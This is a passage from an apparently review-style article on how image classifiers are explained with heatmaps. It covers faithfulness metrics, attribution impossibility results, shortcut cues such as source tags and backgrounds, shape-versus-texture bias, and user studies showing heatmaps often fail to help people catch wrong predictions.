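| ResNet-50: Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-50: Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-50: SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50: Integrated gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.5 |
| ViT-Base: IIA | 20.12 | 4.51 | 39.24 | 29.7 |
| ViT-Base: Transformer Attribution | 18.47 | 4.07 | 37.21 | 27.1 |
| ViT-Base: Generic Attention Explainability | 18.24 | 3.99 | 36.59 | 26.7 |
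| ViT-Base: Attention rollout | 14.66 | 3.15 | 30.20 | 22.5 |
| ViT-Base: Grad-CAM, adapted | 12.49 | 2.70 | 26.81 | 20.6 |

IIA came first on all four metrics, and it did so on the other two networks and on COCO as well. But three of the four researchers helped develop IIA. When IIA came only third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric, the researchers took this as a sign that CDROP may be at fault. They may be right, but the results alone can't show whether the problem is with the method or the metric.

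The new metrics also rank the methods in nearly the same order as the ordinary deletion test. On ResNet-50, that test ranks IIA first, then Score-CAM, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP, which differs from the table only by two swaps between neighbours. The main gain is that someone who asks a contrastive question can now test the answer. The four formulas combine different numbers of probabilities and have no common scale, so the higher PGS and CGS values don't support Elisha and colleagues' inference that groups are easier to explain than single classes.

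### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

Better metrics can't remove every limit. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can fail to show how a model behaves when its input changes. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline.
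- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The possible models include functions that can bend in different ways near the photograph and far from it, as neural networks can.
- The user sees only the attributions and wants to infer something about the model's behaviour, such as whether the score would rise or fall if a feature changed.

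Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. In the worst case, no rule for drawing such a conclusion from their attributions is better than random guessing.

Suppose a model's only input is the amount of haze, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.6 in the photograph, and the model's score is 1 for the baseline and 3 for the photograph. Completeness requires attributions to add up to the change in score, so haze gets an attribution of 2. At 0.6, the score could still be rising, or it could have peaked at 0.5 and be falling. The attribution is 2 either way, so the user can't tell from it whether slightly more haze would raise or lower the score. By linearity, the same problem arises with many features when the model is a sum of such curves, one for each feature.

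The theorem doesn't make these attributions false, because the 2 points still correctly describe the difference from the baseline. If the model is known to be a straight line, they also determine its slope. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. They give the slope at the photograph, but not the effect of a larger change. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may behave better.

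Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For the haze, this means adding and removing it and recording the scores. This tests the model's behaviour directly, but it can take many model runs, and the altered photographs still have to be realistic.

### Disagreement and instability

Tests of faithfulness often contradict one another, and Deng and colleagues note that researchers accept none of them as objective. Methods can also share a bias, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful. VideoMamba reads the first frame of a clip last in the direction that matters most for its decision, so that frame has the least time to fade from the model's running summary. With the mid-sized model on the Kinetics-400 dataset, the first frame got the highest attribution in 86.7 per cent of clips with Layer-CAM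 and 67.0 per cent with LRP, compared with 28.0 per cent with READ and about 6 per cent expected by chance.

Trędowicz and colleagues then fed the model pure noise, with no event in any frame. LRP's attributions still fell steadily from the first frame to the last, with a correlation of −0.72 on a model trained on another dataset, Something-Something v2. READ's correlation was close to zero. This suggests that the order of reading shapes LRP's maps whatever the clip shows. However, that order may also make the model rely more on early frames, in which case LRP's emphasis on them is partly faithful. When the researchers removed and restored whole frames with the same mid-sized model, READ did better than LRP on two datasets and worse on Something-Something v2, so the evidence is mixed.

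Two heatmaps can disagree without either being wrong, because sound methods can differ in how they divide an effect that several image regions produce together. Before choosing between them, a user can check whether both methods measure the same thing, then cover the region where the heatmaps differ and see how the model's output changes.

A change to the image that a person would hardly notice can also move the heatmap's highlighted region without changing the predicted label. This is possible because the label depends only on which class scores highest, whereas many attributions depend on gradients, which can fluctuate sharply between near-identical images, as in the SmoothGrad experiment. Adebayo and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues, two groups who showed that heatmaps can be manipulated in unintended ways.

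The two heatmaps may both be right despite such a shift. If either wheel is enough for the network to recognise a bicycle, a tiny change to the image may switch its main evidence from one wheel to the other. A single heatmap is then weak evidence that the network consistently relies on the highlighted region, and a reassuring one is weak evidence if its supplier could have influenced the result. Recomputing the heatmap for several slightly altered copies of the image shows which regions stay highlighted. Covering those regions in each copy then shows whether the network's score depends on them.

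## What do object recognisers turn out to rely on?

The best-known shortcut revealed by a heatmap involves recognising horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns statistics of local edge patterns into a weighted sum. They had almost the same average precision for "horse", 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

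The network's LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were often brightest in the lower left corner, over a source tag, a line of text that identified the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmaps had suggested. With the tag removed, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. With the tag pasted onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". These are single examples, but across the test images the classifier recognised a considerably larger share of tagged horses than untagged ones.

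Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

### Clustering the heatmaps of a whole dataset

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) that sorts them into groups:

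1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that it most resembles.
4. Work out how many separate groups the links form.
5. Show the groups to a person.

Step 4 uses a matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 elsewhere, and D is a diagonal matrix that lists how many links each heatmap has. If we give each heatmap i a value vᵢ, L replaces it with the sum of vᵢ − vⱼ over the heatmaps j linked to i. This sum is zero everywhere if the values are the same within each group, so L has one zero eigenvalue per separate group. In real data, a few stray links join the groups and the eigenvalues are only close to zero, so the method uses a sudden jump in their size to estimate the number of groups.

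For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising "horse": a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in upright photographs, and a tag in wide ones. Clustering the photographs or the network's heatmaps did not produce such groups. The tag probably formed two groups because its position in the shrunken heatmap depends on the photograph's format. SpRAy could therefore miss a cue that appears in a different place each time.

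SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that manual inspection had missed. The network needs square images, so the software had filled the space beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output, which confirms the finding.

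The evidence that the network relies on hurdles is weaker. It also recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but its heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider, not the hurdle. Hurdles tend to appear with horses in a particular pose, so either the hurdle or the pose could explain the higher recognition rate. Removing the hurdles from the photographs would show which one matters.

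### Shortcuts in ImageNet

The horse tag was an oddity of one small dataset. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They started from the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, where the class score is a weighted sum of activations. For each class, principal component analysis of the terms in this sum split the score exactly into a constant and one part per component:

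S = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15 per cent of the training images.

A person then looked at ten components per class. Each component was shown with the five training images where it was strongest, their Grad-CAM heatmaps, and an image generated by starting from plain grey and making the component as large as possible. The person marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. After a second person checked the labels, 322 components in 233 classes remained. The labelling took about 13 hours.

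To test these suspicions, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that show the cue without the object. Several classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The photographs are unedited, so masks or inpainting can't have caused these errors.

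The researchers collected 75 such photographs each for 100 of the cues. They then measured how often a classifier gives the class a higher probability for a real photograph of the class than for a photograph of the cue alone. A score of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
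| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | Two billion captioned images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The larger ImageNet has classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders, which may explain part of the improvement. The correction in the last column removes a spurious component's positive contribution from the class score. This hardly changes accuracy, so the models mostly don't need these cues to classify ordinary test images.

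The collection includes a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers got it wrong. The scores therefore show that a cue can be enough to trigger a label, but not how often this happens in practice. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides a benchmark for these weaknesses.

### Moving objects onto other backgrounds

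Another way to measure reliance on context is to cut objects out and paste them onto other backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compared accuracy when the same objects were pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and onto random backgrounds. Both sets contain pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy mostly reflects the background.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced this two-way comparison with a scale. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs by inpainting, then inserted objects from 918 classes. They measured the distance between an object and a background by how differently ten classifiers weight their features for the two classes involved. In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairs. The decline remained after they accounted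 for the object's size and position and for visible seams.

This result depends on how distance is defined. Distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves, so the decline applies to backgrounds that are unrelated by a classifier's measure, which a person might not consider unrelated. Some backgrounds made recognition easier as the distance grew, and these were more often human-made surroundings than nature scenes.

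The models still relied mainly on the objects. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower on a plain or noisy background than on the original photographs. Six representative models classified 13.3 per cent of images correctly with the object removed, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

Bersch and colleagues also decoded each patch token of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, into a class. In some misclassified images, many patches matched the correct object, but the extra token that determines the label did not. A map of these patches would highlight the object even though the model's label was wrong. The researchers tested switching the label to the runner-up when the two classes were nearly tied and not too similar, and the runner-up's patches formed a compact cluster. This corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct labels wrong. The correct class was therefore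 often recoverable, although the researchers chose the rule on the same images and don't claim to have found the cause of the errors. Most of the decline with distance came from images in which few patches matched the object.

### When context is evidence and when it is a shortcut

People use context too. A blurred shape in a cycle lane is more likely to be a cyclist than the same shape on a motorway, and a tap is good evidence for a sink, as the heatmaps for detectors showed. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore call a cue harmful only if it triggers the label when the object is absent. This definition covers the bird feeder but not the opposite error, such as missing a cyclist because there is no cycle lane.

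A model can legitimately use context to settle unclear cases if it still relies on the object in clear ones. The link between context and object must also hold where the model will be used. Taps accompany sinks almost everywhere, but the source tag accompanied horses only because many of the pictures came from one website. A heatmap can show that a model uses context, but not whether this link will hold.

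Showing the context without the object and showing the object in a different context together test for both kinds of error. The Waterbirds dataset supports the second test because its training images link types of bird to backgrounds and its test images break that link. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that training with language guidance moved the heatmaps from the background towards the bird and improved accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their type. The improved accuracy is stronger evidence than the heatmaps that the model relied more on the bird.

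### Traces that cover the whole image

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in images. Camera settings can vary with the subject, and in a large collection of web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A heatmap helps little here because the trace covers both the object and the background.

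To confirm the effect, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and applied it to a chosen share of that class's images. As this share grew, the trained ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression. When the link between class and compression was strong, the model did worse on the original test images but better on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training set. This link is much weaker in ImageNet itself. Blurring images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training made the model much less sensitive to compression and camera traces.

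### Texture or shape?

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked which cue wins when two disagree. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 classes. If nₛ answers match the shape and nₜ match the texture, the shape bias is

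nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Shape bias was 95.9 per cent in people, 22.1 per cent in ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent in VGG-16. Training a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81 per cent, so the preference for texture isn't a fixed property of convolutional networks.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the borrowed texture often contains colours and pieces of outline, and that it fills the background as well as the object. They add that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that shape bias rose in every model as the background texture became less prominent, which supports the point about backgrounds.

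Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the tiles. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping strong edges. They also removed colour. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
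| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

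The two designs can give different results for the same model, because one measures which cue wins when the two conflict and the other measures which cue the model can't do without. Suppose a cat's shape adds 3 to the "cat" score, its fur adds 4, and a class needs at least 2 to win. A cat shape with elephant skin gets 3 for "cat" and 4 for "elephant", so the model favours texture and answers "elephant". But it still recognises an ordinary cat when either cue is removed, so it doesn't depend on either one.

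Geirhos and colleagues also use the word "texture" differently from Burgert and colleagues, so part of their dispute is about what to call the same evidence. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture crammed with bottles as a bottle texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape.

The second design also has a weakness, because by the researchers' measures this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The larger drop after shuffling may partly reflect the stronger intervention, or the artificial edges between tiles. The result shows that the basic ResNet-50 needs more than small patches of intact texture, but not that texture is unimportant.

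Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape-bias ratio. A model that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they recognised on average only 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures in the conflict pictures. The researchers therefore made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures and measured how high the models ranked the correct class. On these, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. But the shapes and textures came from different classes, each chosen because its shape or its texture identifies it well, so this balance may not hold for other objects.

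### Newer transformers and vision-language models

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model uses the arrangement of an object's parts, which shuffled tiles and conflicting textures do not show directly. The test uses generated sets of 16 square tiles that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model succeeds only if it recognises both images, and guessing would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time.

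The best of the 86 models came close to human performance and were vision transformers trained either without labels, such as DINOv2, or with captions, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. A SigLIP model solved 77.8 per cent of the pairs, while an ordinary ViT-B/16 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy solved only 23.6 per cent. BagNets, which see only small squares, stayed near chance. Training on repainted images greatly raised the shape bias but hardly increased the share of pairs solved, so a network can learn to ignore texture without learning how the parts fit together.

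Doshi and colleagues also restricted each patch token in a middle layer of DINOv2 to attend only to its near neighbours, and the score fell sharply. Blocking attention to near neighbours instead made little difference, so the model depends on links between distant parts.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that vision-language models had shape biases of 53 to 74 per cent on the conflict pictures when choosing from a list of classes. Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's bias between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. An explanation of such a model is therefore specific to the question as well as the image. The models tested included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which much newer systems have replaced. The shape-bias measure also has the faults described above.

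The cues that networks rely on also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, while those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so texture is legitimate evidence for recognising them.

### The parts that people need

To find out which parts matter to people, Linsley and colleagues created ClickMe, a game whose players mark the regions of an ImageNet photograph that they find most informative. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the maps of these regions from two random halves of the players correlate at 0.66, which limits how well any model can be expected to match them.

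The same work found that among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, a convolutional network from 2016, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) interprets this as a sign that networks use features increasingly different from those people use. The best match, a ResNet-50 trained to resist malicious changes to images, captured about half of the variation in the human maps.

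This comparison relies only on heatmaps. The networks' maps are smoothed gradients, which may describe some architectures better than others, so part of the growing gap could come from the method used to make the maps. The human maps are also limited because they record what people consider informative, which may differ from what they use to recognise an object.

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped images to find the smallest pieces that people could still recognise, then made those pieces slightly smaller. The resulting fall in the share of correct answers is called the recognition gap. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives the gaps they found as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer vision models of the time. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people depend on precise combinations of features that the models did not use.

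However, they had chosen crops at the limit of human recognition, not the models'. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the crops at which networks fail and found the opposite pattern, with much sharper drops in recognition for networks than for people. Sometimes a network recognised one crop but failed on another that differed by a single row or column of pixels. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops for networks. People and networks can thus both depend on a few critical details, but often on different ones. A fair comparison would select the crops for each in the same way and then check which parts disappear when recognition fails.

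## Do these explanations help people judge a recogniser?

A heatmap can correctly show what the model used and still not help the person looking at it, particularly when people and models recognise objects by different details. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared showing people heatmaps with showing them no explanation. Of those 47, 55 per cent found a benefit, 70 per cent found no effect and 30 per cent found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report different results for different conditions.

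How much these explanations help depends largely on the task. A developer may want to predict a model's output or find a shortcut it relies on, while an operator may have to tell right outputs from wrong ones or use the model's output alongside their own judgement to make a decision.

### Predicting what the model will say

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn a model's rules from heatmaps. Participants studied five images labelled by a model, then predicted its labels for seven new images, and did this three times. Some also saw heatmaps for the five images, but nobody saw heatmaps while predicting. A control group saw maps computed from the image alone, in case any coloured picture made people more attentive. After quality checks, about 240 people remained for each of three datasets.

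One model told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how many of each model's labels people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
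| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

None of the six heatmap methods Colin and colleagues tested reliably helped people with the foxes, and scores on the deletion test did not predict which heatmaps would be useful. The researchers suggest that heatmaps help less when the regions highlighted for the two classes look alike. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, so it is enough to know which region the model uses. But if the heatmaps for both foxes highlight the ears, people still don't know which property of the ears the model uses. The heatmaps did help less when the highlighted regions were more similar, but with only three datasets, other differences between them could also explain this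 pattern.

### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also had one visual aid. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial, meaning that tiny deliberate changes had made the classifier fail.

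| Visual aid | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from a search for the most important pixels | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people judged the classifier almost as well with a map unrelated to it as with Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. Showing people similar images can expose a wrong label more directly. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", for example, the lorikeets shown for comparison had a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack.

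This advantage disappeared with adversarial pictures of dogs, where the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the real one and led people to accept the wrong label. With ordinary dog photographs, similar images were still the best aid. People who saw them judged 82.9 per cent of labels correctly, slightly more than the 81.1 per cent for an automatic rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold.

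*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how readily people believe explanations of wrong outputs. In one study, 50 participants saw photographs of birds with Grad-CAM heatmaps for the model's predictions, but not the names of the species. They accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Such judgements barely help to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, the predictions that people accept at these rates will be right 81 per cent of the time.

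In another study, people saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. They succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On the wrong predictions, they identified the species the model had chosen 53.6 per cent of the time. The heatmaps therefore helped people infer the model's choice, but not judge whether it was correct.

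Kim and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, which would have had no basis for judging the predictions because participants didn't know the species names. Their results therefore don't show how much of the misplaced belief came from the heatmaps. They also tested prototype networks, including ProtoPNet, and participants accepted 53.6 per cent of its wrong predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity values and presented the prototypes differently from how such networks use them.

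### Finding a shortcut

The husky experiment is one of several in which heatmaps helped people find a shortcut, and Müller considers the evidence for this use the most consistent. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues that the review covers, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, although they didn't reject it completely. The heatmaps helped when the model relied on a spurious cue, but not when the fault was wrong training labels, reset weights or inputs unlike the training data. In those cases, people mostly ignored the maps and went by the labels.

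The type of heatmap also matters. In a test by Achtibat and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact, but people who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance. This fits the earlier experiment with captions written into photographs, where people who saw integrated gradients or SmoothGrad did about as well as if they had guessed.

Professional developers interviewed for other studies in the review used heatmaps to form hypotheses about what a model relied on and to look for weaknesses. Some stopped searching once a few examples seemed to show a problem, without knowing whether it affected the whole dataset.

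### Deciding together with the model

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that heatmaps help. In one experiment, workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images for defects. In a second, 113 radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. In both experiments, everyone saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

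| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers and the radiologists both did slightly better on average than the AI alone, which scored 95.6 per cent on the products and 82.2 per cent on the X-rays. But only the factory workers became better at catching the AI's mistakes. The radiologists improved by agreeing with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. Their detection rate stayed at 90.4 per cent, so their improvement came from fewer false alarms.

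The factory task suits heatmaps well because a missing component has a definite location and the workers could compare each product with a picture of a faultless one. Müller also finds that heatmaps help when the hard part is knowing where to look. For example, people who studied heatmaps while learning to distinguish similar categories later classified new images more accurately.

In medicine, the results are less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies involving clinicians. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The small gain from adding the heatmap may be due to chance, and 31 per cent of the changes the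 surgeons made because of the explanations were for the worse. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

A heatmap shown without a diagnosis can even make people less accurate. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, then added a heatmap and finally the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. On images with a fracture or other abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66 to 58 per cent after the heatmap and rose to 72 per cent after the diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 cases, so the finding applies mainly to heatmaps from a poor model. Experience seemed to protect people somewhat, since students reported changing their minds after 23.5 per cent of the heatmaps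 and qualified radiographers after 14.3 per cent.

Some large gains come from studies that can't isolate the effect of the heatmap. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. They had already read the same scans without heatmaps, so part of the improvement may come from reading the scans a second time.

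### Trust without accuracy

Of the 33 clinician studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. More trust is only useful if people trust correct outputs more than wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and did not evaluate its content. A well-placed heatmap could have this effect even when the label is wrong, since it suggests that the model used the right area of the image.

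Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the heatmaps by hand, so a flaw in a particular attribution method can't explain the result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026). Of these, 88 per cent said it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

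Many recent user studies would not detect this problem. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students how much a heatmap made them trust a classification. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people guessed from a heatmap which class the model was focusing on. In *ConEx*, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. Such tests can show that an explanation is convincing or readable, but not that it helps people catch errors.

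### Similar images and named concepts

In Müller's review, ordinary heatmaps did worse than extended versions or other kinds of explanation in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them. Every study that combined heatmaps with information about concepts found the combination more helpful than heatmaps alone, probably because heatmaps show only which parts of the image the model used, and the concepts add what it recognised there.

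For clinicians, similar cases and counterfactual images also have better results than heatmaps, though much of the evidence concerns opinions. In the most rigorous comparison, with 118 participants, counterfactual images improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than LIME or LRP heatmaps, but the participants weren't medical experts. A smaller study with 16 participants measured diagnostic accuracy, which rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent when the system showed similar cases. In another study, showing ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and the match between trust and correctness. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians think, whereas they can look at a highlighted region passively.

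Three small studies of prostate scans suggest that explanations based on concepts may help radiologists more than heatmaps do. In two of the studies, each with ten radiologists, participants got little from heatmaps, which they found hard to interpret and badly placed. In the third, seven radiologists who used interactive explanations based on concepts reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. This result is promising, but the studies differ in design, so they don't compare the two methods directly.

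### When time is short

An operator facing an abnormal situation may have only seconds to decide whether to believe the recogniser, and people tend to rely more on automation when they have little time. In a pathology experiment with 28 participants, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that an index of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while confidence hardly changed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also found that people followed an automated aid most when they had the least time. This improved their overall results because the aid was usually right, but accuracy fell when it was wrong.

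An automated aid doesn't necessarily offset the effect of time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low time pressure to 83.7 per cent under high pressure, mainly because participants missed more targets. Across both conditions, they did slightly worse with an automated aid than without one.

Unlike these three experiments, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested explanations, comparing LIME, written explanations and no explanation. Time pressure made people rely on the AI less appropriately. A measure of their resistance to wrong advice fell by 6 per cent without explanations and by 8 per cent with written ones, so the written explanations did not lessen the decline.

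Studies that combine heatmaps with a time limit don't settle the question either. In *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, pathologists read 100 slides in an hour, but the AI-assisted group received both a heatmap and a probability score, so the effect of the heatmap can't be separated from that of the score. The factory workers at Siemens had 35 minutes for 200 images, or 10.5 seconds each, but needed only about five seconds, so they were under little time pressure.

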